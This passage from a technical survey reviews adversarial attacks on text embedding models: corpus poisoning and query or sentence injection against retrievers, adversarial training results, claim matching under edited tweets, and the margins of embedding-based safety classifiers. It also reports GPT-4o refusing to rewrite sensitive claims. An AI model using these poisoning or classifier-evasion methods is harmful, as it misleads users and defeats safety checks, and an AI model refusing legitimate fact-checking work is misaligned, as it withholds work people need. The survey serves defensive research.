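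Ben-Tov and Sharif connect a retriever's vulnerability to two properties: its similarity measure and how evenly its embeddings are spread. Retrievers that use the dot product were more vulnerable, and the passages planted against them had unusually long vectors. Among those that use cosine similarity, E5 was more vulnerable than MiniLM. E5's embeddings crowd together, so even random pairs of texts have a high similarity, while MiniLM's are spread more evenly. That fits the idea that one vector can be similar to many queries when the queries lie close together, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause because it covers only nine models, which differ in many other ways.

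Results for Contriever are a poor guide to how current retrievers behave. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) planted 50 passages for each of three query sets and again counted how often they appeared in the top 20 results. The passages misled Contriever on 89.3% to 99.5% of queries. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which is built on a large language model, the range was 0.3% to 11.0%, and for GTE the rate was zero on all three sets. Another such model, Linq, was misled on 43.8% of queries in one set, so building a retriever on a large language model does not guarantee protection. Larger versions of Qwen3 tended to resist better. On the hardest set, the attack succeeded on 25.1% of queries against the 0.6-billion-parameter version and 11.0% against the 8-billion-parameter version.

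Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues also found that models with more crowded embeddings were more vulnerable to poisoning on one of the three sets, with a correlation of 0.91 across seven models. They then trained a small Qwen3 model to spread its embeddings, which lowered the average similarity between texts from 0.801 to 0.139. The training did not consistently make the model more robust to altered queries. They did not report testing the model against planted passages, so spreading the embeddings might still help against those.

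Most of these attacks require the retriever's weights, and a passage made for one retriever rarely works on another. Zhong and colleagues measured success rates below 0.5% even between Contriever and its fine-tuned version. For the newer retrievers, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues found that such passages worked on fewer than 1% of queries for every pair of models. A developer who fine-tunes a public encoder and keeps the result private therefore gains some protection from passages made for the public version. An attacker might still train an imitation of the private encoder and use it to make new passages.

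### Injected queries and sentences

In content injection, an attacker adds text to a passage without changing the original words. This requires no access to the model's weights. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested two main forms on five retrievers. Query injection puts the search query into an unrelated passage, much as web pages once repeated keywords to fool search engines. Sentence injection puts an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement, into a relevant passage.

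A rough calculation shows why repeating the query helps. Many retrievers, including E5, average the token vectors to get the passage vector. Suppose a query has 8 tokens and an unrelated passage has 72. Added once, the query supplies 10% of the tokens, and added three times it supplies 25%. If the query part and the passage part have average vectors of equal length at right angles, and the query part points the same way as the query's own vector, the cosine similarity is

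$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}}$$

where $w$ is the query's share of the tokens. This gives 0.11 for one copy and 0.32 for three. A real encoder also lets the tokens influence each other, so the figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

In Tamber and Lin's experiments, a random passage with one copy of the query at the start never reached the top five on a fine-tuned E5 model. With three copies, it ranked first in 20.4% of cases and in the top five in 46.8%. The unsupervised E5 model, which had only contrastive pre-training, was more vulnerable to one copy, ranking the passage first in 6.8% of cases and in the top five in 18.4%.

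Sentence injection reversed the order of the two E5 models. After the team added an unrelated sentence to the best passage for a query, the altered passage stayed in the top five in 66.4% of cases with the fine-tuned model and 33.2% with the unsupervised one. Most of the passage still answers the query, so keeping it in the top five is not necessarily an encoder error, but it does harm by showing the unwanted sentence too. In 9.9% of cases, the fine-tuned model ranked the altered passage first, above the clean original, which is hard to defend.

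Filtering out such passages is difficult. Tamber and Lin trained classifiers to detect injected text and also tried GPT-4o with a more careful prompt, but both methods often missed it, especially in unfamiliar subjects and styles. So it makes sense to ask whether training can make the retriever itself resist injection.

### Five kinds of training against five kinds of manipulation

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained the same search encoder in several ways and ran the same attacks on every version. They started with the unsupervised E5 model, which is the size of BERT-base, and fine-tuned it on labelled searches from the MS MARCO, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and FEVER datasets. Each training example has a query, one relevant passage and seven irrelevant ones. The basic contrastive loss, with a temperature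 of 0.01, trains the encoder to pick the relevant passage from the eight.

They added five kinds of adversarial training to this loss, one at a time:

- Random edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps replace a token with one that the gradient predicts will raise the score.
- PGD perturbs the token vectors of queries and passages.
- Injection training adds unrelated sentences to passages and queries to irrelevant passages.
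- Paraphrase training gives a passage and a language model's rewording of it similar scores.

For random edits, gradient-guided swaps and injected sentences, the extra loss penalises an altered passage $p'$ only if it scores higher than the original $p$:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sim}(q,p')-\mathrm{sim}(q,p)\big)^2$$

The weight $w$ sets how strongly training penalizes an edit that raises a passage's score. Suppose the original passage scores 0.60. If an edit raises the score to 0.65, the penalty is $0.0025\,w$. If an edit lowers it to 0.40, there is no penalty. RobustSentEmbed instead trains the embedding of an altered sentence to move back towards the original, whichever way it has shifted. For injected queries, the penalty applies if the irrelevant passage scores higher than the relevant one.

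The PGD variant takes a similar approach to RobustSentEmbed. It takes a single gradient step from a random start, within a radius $\epsilon$, and training minimises the sum of the clean loss and the loss on the perturbed vectors, weighted equally. RobustSentEmbed takes more steps, gives its main adversarial term a weight of 1/128 and needs no labels, so the results give some evidence about its type of training but don't measure RobustSentEmbed itself.

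A sixth encoder combined all the methods except paraphrase training, which had done little on its own. Tamber and colleagues trained each single-method encoder at three strengths, and aimed to set the medium one where loss on unaltered validation data was lowest.

#### What counts as a successful attack

The attacks used queries from two public search evaluations, for which people had rated passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The results were ranked against all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages. The five manipulations have different success criteria, so their success rates are not comparable.

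Three of the attacks edit an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. They use random edits, gradient-guided swaps, or replacements that a language model scores as plausible in context. Only the gradient-guided attack needs the encoder's weights. The search runs for up to 512 steps and scores 256 candidate texts per step, for a maximum of 131,072. By comparison, the 2021 benchmark of defences by Li, Xu and colleagues allowed about 2,200 queries for an average news item. Tamber and colleagues attacked three passages per search query, and their published rates are consistent with a total of 291 passages.

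Sentence injection succeeds if adding an unrelated sentence to a perfectly relevant passage raises its score at all. Query injection succeeds if an irrelevant passage containing the query ranks first. For both, the team inserted the text directly at the start, middle or end of the passage, and also had a language model work it in more smoothly.

### Results for the retriever

The table gives the results at medium strength. For the three editing attacks, the number in brackets is the average number of steps, counting each failed attack as 512. Search quality is the average NDCG@10 over 12 test collections. NDCG@10 is a standard measure that is higher when a retriever places relevant passages nearer the top of its first ten results.

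| Training | Random edits: success, % (steps) | Gradient-guided swaps: success, % (steps) | Language-model swaps: success, % (steps) | Sentence injection: success, % | Query injection: success, % | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 99.7 (62.7) | 100 (16.2) | 100 (33.9) | 31.2 | 4.31 | 57.0 |
| Random edits | 94.8 (161) | 100 (20.3) | 100 (38.5) | 29.5 | 3.48 | 57.4 |
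| Gradient-guided swaps | 99.7 (66.4) | 100 (18.4) | 100 (35.2) | 30.2 | 3.74 | 56.8 |
| PGD | 98.6 (80.2) | 100 (17.4) | 100 (36.2) | 28.2 | 3.99 | 58.1 |
| Injection | 99.3 (63.8) | 100 (16.0) | 100 (33.9) | 10.2 | 1.70 | 57.0 |
| Paraphrase | 99.7 (62.0) | 100 (16.1) | 100 (34.1) | 29.6 | 3.88 | 57.3 |
| Combined | 93.5 (163) | 100 (24.2) | 100 (44.0) | 10.4 | 1.28 | 57.7 |

The gradient-guided swaps defeated every version. PGD raised the average number of swaps needed from 16.2 to 17.4, and the combined training raised it to 24.2. The gain against random edits was larger, from 62.7 steps to 163, but 93.5% of those attacks still succeeded.

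Training on random edits protected better against gradient-guided swaps than training on those swaps did, even at the strongest settings, where the averages were 24.3 steps for random edits and 21.8 for swaps. The two methods' settings are not directly comparable, but the result agrees with the LEAF experiments, in which random character edits accounted for more than half of the gain on news texts.

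Injection training cut successful sentence injections by two thirds and query injections by 61%, with no loss of search quality. A random sentence still raises the score 10.4% of the time on average, and an attacker can try several. If the chances were independent, at least one of ten sentences would succeed 67% of the time, compared with 98% without adversarial training. They are not really independent, since some passages' scores are easier to raise than others, but choosing the best of several sentences would still increase the success rate.

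PGD produced the best search quality, 58.1, although it did little against most of the attacks. This fits the view of Miyato and colleagues that perturbing word vectors is a way to improve accuracy rather than a defence. The benefit depends on the size of the perturbation. At the strongest PGD setting, average quality was still 57.3, but quality on Natural Questions fell from 51.6 to 42.5. Gains on other collections, such as FEVER, hid that loss in the average.

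The 100% success rates may include some passages that were no longer irrelevant after editing. In one published example, the query is whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the original passage is about trees. After 113 plausible word swaps, the second half mentions coffee, craving and muscle mass, which is closer to the subject but still doesn't answer the question. Tamber and colleagues describe no human check of the edited passages, so the number of swaps is more useful than the success rate alone. An attack that succeeds after 16 swaps has probably made the encoder rank a much less relevant text first than one that needs 100.

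### Training strength and transfer between attacks

Robustness transfer means that training against one kind of change also protects against another. To measure it, Tamber and colleagues checked whether stronger training of each kind made the encoder more robust to each attack. For every query, they compared the untrained, weak, medium and strong versions using Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 if every increase in strength makes the encoder more robust and 0 if there is no consistent order. The table reverses the signs for the two injection attacks, where a lower success rate means more robustness, so a positive number always means that robustness tended to rise with training strength.

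| Attack | Random-edit training | Gradient-guided training | PGD training | Injection training | Paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Language-model swaps | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sentence injection | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Query injection | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.10 |

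The correlations show how regular an improvement is, not how large. The correlation would be 1 whether the average number of steps rose from 16 to 17, 18 and 19 or from 16 to 100, 200 and 400. PGD's correlation of 0.58 for sentence injection is close to its 0.62 for gradient-guided swaps, but the strongest PGD training lowered the sentence-injection rate only from 31.2% to 27.0%. The strongest injection training lowered it to 4.5%.

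Against edits to existing words, the strongest PGD training nearly doubled the number of steps for random edits, from 62.7 to 124. It increased steps by 35% for gradient-guided swaps and 22% for language-model swaps. PGD therefore transfers better to word edits than to injected text, at least at full strength, but at medium strength the difference is clear only for random edits. An exact comparison is impossible because steps and success rates are different units.

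Similar experiments with a reranker and a reward model support the pattern. A reranker takes a query and a passage together and outputs a score, while a reward model scores a chatbot's answers. PGD's correlations were between 0.17 and 0.68 for the editing attacks, but only between −0.20 and 0.17 for injection.

The PGD objective suggests why training gives some protection against word swaps. The perturbation that most increases the contrastive loss raises the scores of irrelevant passages and lowers the score of the relevant one, and training counteracts both effects. Swapping words in an irrelevant passage is also meant to raise that passage's score and, like PGD, changes the vectors of existing tokens without adding new tokens. Swaps move a few vectors much further than PGD does, which may be why the protection is only partial.

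Sentence injection differs in both respects. It adds tokens, which no perturbation of the existing vectors can reproduce, and it succeeds when a relevant passage's score rises. PGD training never penalises a relevant passage for scoring too high, since a higher score lowers the loss. The encoder needs to be sensitive to the added text, because an unrelated sentence should lower the score. Query injection does raise the score of an irrelevant passage, as in PGD training, but it does so by adding text that matches the query exactly. To resist it, an encoder has to distinguish a passage that repeats a question from one that answers it, and small perturbations provide no examples of that difference. Tamber and colleagues did not test these explanations, which would not lead us to expect the small but consistent gain against sentence injection.

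A retriever may also be limited because it encodes each passage before it receives the query. It can't mark a sentence as irrelevant, because another user may be searching for that sentence. The reranker reads the query and passage together, and injection training lowered its sentence-injection rate from 21.1% to 0.2%, while the retriever's rate fell from 31.2% to 10.2%. But the reranker was also built on a newer and larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the texts together.

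### Small search budgets

An attack budget is how much an attacker may search. Tamber and colleagues ran the random-edit attack with two budgets, against both the encoder without adversarial training and the one with the strongest random-edit training. The smaller budget allowed up to 128 steps and 64 candidates per step, or one sixteenth of the candidates in the full search.

| Attack success rate (%) | Up to 8,192 candidates | Up to 131,072 candidates |
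|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 72.16 | 99.66 |
| Strong random-edit training | 9.28 | 78.01 |

The defence appears to stop 87% of otherwise successful attacks with the small budget, and it stops 22% with the large one. Both columns use the same encoders.

The difference arises because the training mostly delays the attack. If every attack takes 60 steps on an ordinary encoder and 260 on a defended one, the defence makes attacks a little over four times as long. With a limit of 128 steps, the success rates are 100% and 0%, so the defence looks perfect. With a limit of 512, both rates are 100% and it looks worthless. Reporting the number of steps, or success rates at several step limits, shows the delay directly.

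How much the delay helps depends on the attacker. Someone who has to submit each version of a page to a live search engine can't easily test 131,072 of them. But anyone can download a public encoder and test versions on their own computer, where extra steps only take more computing time.

Older success rates need the same caution. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the method of Zhong and colleagues on E5 and found that it placed a passage in the top ten for only 35% of known queries, while their own attack did so for all of them. The older method failed partly because it optimised a list of tokens, and once the tokens were turned into ordinary text, the tokenizer often split that text differently. A low success rate can therefore reflect a faulty attack rather than a strong encoder. The zero success rate for GTE in the 2026 comparison by Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues also comes from an attack of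 the older type, and a stronger one might do better.

The rates for RobustSentEmbed under word-substitution attacks probably also overstate its robustness. The attacks needed more queries against RobustSentEmbed than against USCAL, which would be expected if the training delayed successful attacks rather than preventing them. Some of the attacks that failed would probably succeed with a longer search.

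However, they would not all have to fail. TextFooler requires the new words and sentences to be similar enough to the originals, and more searching does not relax this requirement. If no permitted version of a text changes the prediction, the attack fails at any search budget. The search attacks of Tamber and colleagues have no similarity limits, because they can succeed even if they turn an irrelevant passage into nonsense. Their success rates of nearly 100% therefore don't predict what a thorough search would achieve against RobustSentEmbed. Testing this would require increasing only the search budget while keeping the limits on edits fixed.

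### Reward models

Tamber and colleagues also applied the combined training to reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. The language model learns to produce answers with high scores, so it may exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving its answers. The team trained versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters using either an ordinary reward model or one with combined adversarial training. With the adversarially trained reward model, at medium strength, the language model drifted less from its starting point. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the answers on prompts from two public collections, seeing each pair in both orders. It preferred the version trained with the adversarial reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the other version in 40% to 43%, depending on a training setting. The rest were ties. The advantage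 was statistically significant but small, and no people judged the answers. Reward models also differ from sentence embedding models, because they read the prompt and answer together and output one number instead of compressing a text into a vector for many later comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that similar adversarial training can help a different kind of scoring model, but it did not measure how far an edit moves an embedding.

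## Fact-checkers and claims that change as they spread

In corpus poisoning, the attacker edits the stored passages and the users' queries are genuine, whereas fact-checkers can trust the articles in their own collection but the claims they look up keep changing. People who repeat a false claim online put it in capitals, replace one name with another or rewrite it in their own dialect, usually without meaning to fool an encoder.

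### Claim matching

Checking a claim takes time, so fact-checkers want to reuse their results. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) defines claim matching as identifying pairs of claims that the same fact-check can address. A retriever treats each new post as a query and ranks the claims already checked. If the right one ranks near the top, one fact-check can cover many versions of the claim. The collections are large, and the database for ClaimReview, a shared data format for publishing fact-checks, has more than 250,000 claims, according to *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026).

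In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested how well encoders match claims that users have edited. They took tweets with known fact-checks and made six kinds of edit that fact-checkers see in practice.

| Edit | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Casing | Standard capitalisation | Everything in capitals |
| Typos, abbreviations and slang | Version with the fewest changes | Version with the most changes |
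| Negation | One negation | Double negation |
| Entity replacement | One name replaced | All names replaced |
| Rewriting by a language model | Version with the fewest changes | Version with the most changes |
| Dialect | No levels: African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish and Jamaican Patois | |

This gives up to 14 versions of each tweet. A program changed the capitalization, and GPT-4o made the other edits, producing five candidates each time. With a different prompt, GPT-4o then compared each candidate with the original tweet and its fact-check. It kept a candidate only if the fact-check still applied, the main claim was the same and the text read like something a social media user would write.

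These conditions differ from a text attack in two ways. An edit's validity depends on the fact-check rather than on another encoder's similarity score, which was the weak point of TextFooler and similar attacks. Nobody searches for edits that make a particular encoder fail, so the results describe ordinary edits, and a deliberate attacker could do more damage.

Three members of the team checked 60 edits by hand, 20 each of typos, entity replacements and dialect changes. GPT-4o had accepted half of them and rejected the rest. It had made the intended kind of edit in 96.70% of cases. All 30 accepted edits passed the human check, a precision of 100%. Recall was only 55.67%, and the detailed figures imply that about 24 of the 30 rejected edits were also acceptable. If GPT-4o tends to reject the more unusual edits, the test is easier than real posts would be. The hand check didn't include language-model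 rewrites or negations, even though the validity of negations is the most open to dispute.

### Which edits affect which encoders

The main dataset, CheckThat22, has 202 test tweets and 14,231 short statements of checked claims. A second, FactCheckTweet, has 537 test tweets and 59,951 full articles. The measure is mean average precision over the top 20 results. If a tweet has only one matching fact-check, its average precision is 1 divided by the fact-check's rank, or 0 if the fact-check is not in the top 20. Three tweets whose fact-checks rank first, second and 30th would score 1, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

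The next table shows how scores on CheckThat22 changed after the tweets were edited. The first two encoders have about 100 million parameters, sentence-t5-large has 335 million and SFR-Embedding-Mistral has 7 billion. BM25, which matches words, is included for comparison.

| Edit | all-distilroberta-v1 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | sentence-t5-large | SFR-Embedding-Mistral | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
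| All capitals | −35.4 | 0.0 | −9.9 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Fewest typos | −15.8 | −8.3 | −2.1 | −0.7 | −15.2 |
| Most typos | −13.9 | −8.4 | −5.4 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Single negation | +1.8 | +0.2 | −27.2 | −1.2 | +0.5 |
| Double negation | +2.4 | −4.2 | −14.7 | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| All names replaced | −5.4 | −9.8 | −5.4 | −1.1 | −12.4 |
| Most rewriting | +5.3 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Jamaican Patois | −11.4 | −7.5 | −3.4 | −0.9 | −6.7 |
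| Nigerian Pidgin | −6.6 | −8.5 | −3.2 | −1.2 | −5.0 |

Because there are at most 202 tweets, a change of a point or two comes from only a handful of them. The large drops are much larger than this, and Magomere and colleagues trace them to the tokenizer, the training data and the size of the model.

The models' tokenizers explain the results for capitals. The tokenizer of all-distilroberta-v1 treats "apple" and "Apple" as different tokens, so a tweet in capitals becomes an unfamiliar sequence. The tokenizer of all-mpnet-base-v2 ignores case, so the encoder receives the same input with or without capitals and its score can't change. Developers can fix the problem in all-distilroberta-v1 without training by standardising capitalisation before encoding the text.

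Sentence-t5-large probably dropped 27.2 points under a single negation because of its training data. Its developers trained it on natural language inference with contradictions as hard negatives, like the supervised version of SimCSE, which taught it to move a sentence away from its negation. Instructor-large, another T5-based encoder of the same size, was trained differently and lost only 4.1 points, which suggests that training matters more here than architecture. Magomere and colleagues also suggest that SFR-Embedding-Mistral handles typos and dialect well because its underlying language model learned from social media posts.

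The evidence that larger encoders are more robust is weaker. The two encoders with 7 billion parameters, SFR-Embedding-Mistral and NV-Embed-v2, were the most robust on CheckThat22, but they were also trained on different data from the smaller ones. Under negation, sentence-t5-large did worse than the smaller sentence-t5-base, which lost 21.4 points. Magomere and colleagues found no significant correlation between the length of an encoder's vectors and how many points it lost.

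The large encoders weren't robust to every change either. On FactCheckTweet, replacing all the names lowered SFR-Embedding-Mistral's score by 9.4 points and NV-Embed-v2's by 13.0, compared with 11.1 for all-distilroberta-v1. Some of that loss may be justified. One of the team's examples changes "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study", and an article showing that Harvard published no such study doesn't show whether Oxford did.

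### When a negated claim needs the same fact-check

In the Sentence Smith test, sentence-t5-large was the best of 29 encoders at distinguishing a sentence from a version with a different meaning, but it was the worst of the 12 search models on negated claims in CheckThat22. Its strong response to changes in meaning probably explains both results.

Whether an encoder is wrong to ignore a negation depends on the task. Magomere and colleagues give the claim "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" and the negated version "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu". The two sentences disagree, so a similarity test should score an encoder higher for separating them. But an article that compares the death rates of the two diseases helps to check both claims, so a claim matcher should find it for either one. A parent looking for medicines that are not safe for children, however, needs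 an encoder that responds to "not". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) reports that dense retrievers underperform on queries with negation.

One encoder can in principle meet both demands, because both tests compare similarities rather than requiring fixed values. Let $s$ be a checked claim, $p$ a paraphrase of it, $n$ its negation and $u$ any other checked claim. The two requirements are

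$$\mathrm{sim}(s,p)>\mathrm{sim}(s,n)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathrm{sim}(n,s)>\mathrm{sim}(n,u)$$

An encoder that gives the paraphrase a similarity of 0.95, the negation 0.85 and the nearest other claim 0.60 meets both requirements. Lowering the negation's similarity to 0.55 would violate the second requirement, which is harder to meet when the collection has many claims on the same subject. No single fixed cutoff suits both a duplicate filter and a claim matcher. With the original similarities, a cutoff of 0.90 would stop the filter from treating the negation as a duplicate, but the matcher would need a cutoff below 0.85 to find it.

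After finding the right fact-check, a platform must also decide what to do with the post. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* analysed 214,646 claims from ClaimReview, of which fact-checkers had rated 76.3% false or misleading, so someone who denies one of those claims is often correcting it. If a platform copied the verdict onto every matching post, it would label many corrections as false. A person, or a model that reads the post and the fact-check together, has to decide whether the post makes the claim or denies it.

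Edits can also add up until the fact-check no longer applies. *MPCG* (2025) simulated several rounds of rewriting by language models and found that the meaning of claims drifted while the topic stayed the same. All the edits in CheckThat22 and FactCheckTweet are a single step from the original tweet, so they don't test whether an encoder correctly handles claims that have been rewritten several times.

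Magomere and colleagues discuss RobustSentEmbed as earlier work but do not test it. If its training makes it less sensitive to changes in meaning, that could help with negated claims. Capitals might still cause it trouble if its tokenizer is case-sensitive, since capitalizing a claim can change nearly every token.

### What a reranker recovers

Many search systems pass the encoder's best results to a reranker for a closer comparison. Magomere and colleagues used bge-reranker-v2-gemma, which is based on a small language model, to reorder the top 50 results. It scored almost as well as GPT-4o in a preliminary comparison and cost much less to run. The table shows the change an edit causes on CheckThat22, first for the encoder alone and then with the reranker.

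| Encoder and edit | Encoder alone | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| all-distilroberta-v1, all capitals | −35.4 | −25.5 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, all names replaced | −9.8 | −1.3 |
| sentence-t5-large, single negation | −27.2 | −18.5 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, single negation | +0.2 | −6.7 |
| NV-Embed-v2, single negation | −0.5 | −7.6 |

Reranking raised the score of all-distilroberta-v1 on tweets in capitals by 30.4 points. Judging by the figures, it also raised the score on the unedited tweets by about 20 points, so the loss caused by the capitals shrank by only about 10. A reranker can't help if the encoder leaves the right fact-check out of the top 50.

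The last two rows show a loss that appears only after reranking. The encoders had handled the negated claims well, but the reranker seems to have scored correct matches lower because of the negation. With NV-Embed-v2, reranking lowered the score on CheckThat22 under all 14 edits. When the encoder is this strong, Magomere and colleagues suggest giving the reranker fewer candidates or omitting it.

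Reranking was more useful on FactCheckTweet, where it improved every encoder's results on edited tweets. The reranker could process whole articles there, while the encoders compared the tweet with one paragraph at a time. But when all the names were changed, reranking widened the gap between unedited and edited tweets for all-mpnet-base-v2 from 3.7 points to 10.5, because it helped the unedited tweets more.

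### Training the encoder or rewriting the claim

Magomere and colleagues tried three remedies on all-mpnet-base-v2, a small encoder that is popular for search, and measured the results without a reranker.

The first approach is to fine-tune the encoder on 1,195 tweets from CheckThat22 with a contrastive loss. A tweet and its fact-check form the positive pair. The negatives are the other fact-checks in the batch and an incorrect one that BM25 ranks high. The encoder learns from the labels which texts belong together, so a tweet and its fact-check can be a positive pair even if they contradict each other.

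The second is knowledge distillation, in which a frozen copy of the encoder, $M$, supplies targets for the copy in training, $\hat M$. For two versions $s$ and $t$ of a claim, training minimises

$$\|M(s)-\hat M(s)\|^2+\|M(s)-\hat M(t)\|^2$$

averaged over the batch. The first term keeps the new embedding of $s$ close to the old one, and the second pulls the embedding of $t$ to the same place. LEAF also trains towards a frozen encoder's vectors, but it searches for damaging edits at every step, whereas here GPT-4o wrote the edits in advance. They made 11,593 pairs of an original and an edited claim, which the team expanded to 70,954 by also pairing edited versions with each other. In such a pair, the target is the old encoder's vector for an edited claim. One claim can therefore have several targets, and the new encoder has to settle on a compromise between them.

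The third remedy, claim normalization, leaves the encoder unchanged. GPT-4o rewrites each post in a standard form before the search. *SUCEA* (2025) uses a related method to find evidence about claims deliberately worded to be difficult. A language model uses the first search results to rephrase each part of the claim, and the system then searches again.

The table gives scores on CheckThat22. In each cell, the first number is for the unedited tweets and the second for the edited ones.

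| Method | Typos | Negation | Names replaced | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 76 / 68 | 78 / 74 | 76 / 66 | 74 / 65 |
| Distillation | 83 / 73 | 84 / 81 | 83 / 77 | 81 / 80 |
| Fine-tuning | 90 / 77 | 90 / 85 | 89 / 80 | 88 / 80 |
| Normalization | 77 / 78 | 80 / 79 | 76 / 75 | 74 / 73 |
| Fine-tuning and normalization | 89 / 89 | 85 / 87 | 89 / 87 | 88 / 86 |
| All three | 90 / 88 | 90 / 85 | 89 / 89 | 89 / 87 |
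| NV-Embed-v2, no remedy | 98 / 98 | 97 / 94 | 97 / 97 | 97 / 96 |

Fine-tuning improved the encoder's scores but did not make it more robust. Its score on tweets with typos rose by 9 points, but its score on unedited tweets rose by 14, so the gap between them grew from 8 points to 13. Normalization removed nearly all of the difference between edited and unedited tweets but barely changed the score on unedited ones. Using both gave a high score and almost no loss from editing. Magomere and colleagues put the largest gain on this dataset at 17 points, but their table contains larger ones, such as the rise from 66 to 89 on tweets with replaced names when all three remedies were used.

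The same model wrote the edits, produced the distillation data and normalized the claims, which may inflate the measured gains from distillation and normalization. A better test uses 721 claims from Meedan, a non-profit that supports fact-checkers who run tiplines on WhatsApp. These claims are longer than the tweets, cover other topics and come from a different period. The original encoder scored 52.5 on them. Distillation raised this by only 1.4 points, compared with 5 to 15 points on the edited tweets. Normalization added 5.5 points and fine-tuning 7.3. Fine-tuning with normalization scored highest, at 62.1, a gain of almost 10 points. Adding distillation to that combination lowered the score slightly. Distillation on four kinds of synthetic edit seems to transfer less well to new claims than fine-tuning on what fact-checkers count as a match.

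Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026), in *Claim2Vec*, applied the fine-tuning approach to many languages. They started with BGE-M3, a multilingual encoder that had split claims needing the same fact-check into separate groups because of differences in wording or language. They fine-tuned it on 28,000 positive pairs of similar claims, mostly about world politics, and tested it on claims about Covid-19. In the training topics, the average cosine distance between matching claims fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, while the distance between non-matching claims rose from 0.42 to 0.52. The encoder therefore improved mainly by moving non-matching claims further apart, which is enough for matching because matching depends on the order of the results.

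Each remedy has drawbacks. Fine-tuning requires human-labelled pairs, and distillation requires a language model to write edits. After either one, the developer must re-embed the stored fact-checks. Normalization requires a call to a large language model for every post, which adds delay and expense. GPT-4o also refused to rewrite two claims with sensitive political or religious content, which is a serious problem for a tool meant to handle misinformation.

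An alternative is to use a larger encoder, such as NV-Embed-v2, which scored 64.0 on Meedan's claims without any remedy, about 2 points more than the best version of the small encoder. It is slower, and its vectors have 4,096 numbers instead of 768. At four bytes per number, storing one vector for each of 250,000 claims would take about 4.1 gigabytes instead of 0.8. Storage is a minor obstacle for a collection of short claims, but splitting full articles into paragraphs would multiply the space needed. The larger encoder may even be cheaper for an organisation that already plans to call GPT-4o on every post.

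## Safety classifiers built on embeddings

A safety classifier compares each text's embedding with a fixed boundary, whereas a claim matcher compares embeddings with each other and works as long as the right fact-check stays closer to the post than any other fact-check. To build a safety classifier, a developer freezes an encoder, embeds several thousand texts labelled toxic or harmless, and trains a small classifier on the embeddings. Checking a new comment or prompt then takes little computation beyond one run of the encoder.

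Some developers use a separate sentence encoder. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) combined Sentence-BERT embeddings with classical classifiers. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a multilingual content moderator, needed only 26,207 training texts. Its developers tested six embedding models with the same classifier, and the best, from OpenAI, scored up to 20% higher than the next best. They warn that this ranking may not hold on other data.

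Other classifiers take the vector from inside the language model that answers the prompt. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) describes a classifier with two hidden layers that takes its input from one layer of an unmodified model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies linear classifiers, called linear probes, to values the model has already computed while generating its answer. This avoids running a second encoder, but it makes the classifier depend on a language model that its owner may want to update.

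### The margin condition

A linear classifier such as logistic regression computes a score $w^\top z+b$ from the embedding $z$ and flags the text if the score is positive. Suppose an edit moves the embedding by $\delta$. The score then changes by $w^\top\delta$, which can't exceed $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$ in size. The decision is therefore certain to hold if

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{|w^\top z+b|}{\|w\|}$$

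The right-hand side is the margin, the distance from the embedding to the boundary. Whether a move longer than the margin changes the decision depends on its direction.

High cosine similarity between a text's embeddings before and after an edit does not guarantee that the classifier's decision stays the same. Two vectors of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are $\sqrt{2-2\times0.98}=0.2$ apart. If a toxic comment lies 0.15 from the boundary, an edit that moves it 0.2 straight towards the boundary puts it 0.05 inside the harmless side. An edit that moves it parallel to the boundary doesn't change the decision. To guarantee the decision for a text 0.1 from the boundary, the similarity has to stay above 0.995.

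Moving an embedding in a random direction is much less dangerous than moving it in a direction an attacker chooses, for the reason Goodfellow and colleagues gave for images. With 768 coordinates, a random move of length 0.2 typically shifts the vector towards or away from the classifier's boundary by only about $0.2/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.007.

A robust encoder helps if it reduces $\delta$ without also reducing the margins. If training halves every distance in the embedding space, edits move the vectors half as far, but the vectors also lie half as far from the boundary, so the same decisions change. The encoder's developer can't check this during contrastive training, because the boundary doesn't exist until someone trains a classifier.

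The word "robust" also covers three different failures of such a classifier:

| Failure | What changes | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Edited input | The wording of a text | Edit the test texts |
| Unfamiliar input | The kind of text | Leave a whole dataset out of the training |
| Changed encoder | The encoder under the classifier | Encode the same texts with the old and new versions |

Contrastive adversarial training addresses edited input. It offers no obvious protection against unfamiliar input whose embedding starts on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary, and a very stable encoder would keep it there. The training also doesn't prepare a classifier for a new encoder, since it only perturbs inputs to the current one.

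### A changed encoder

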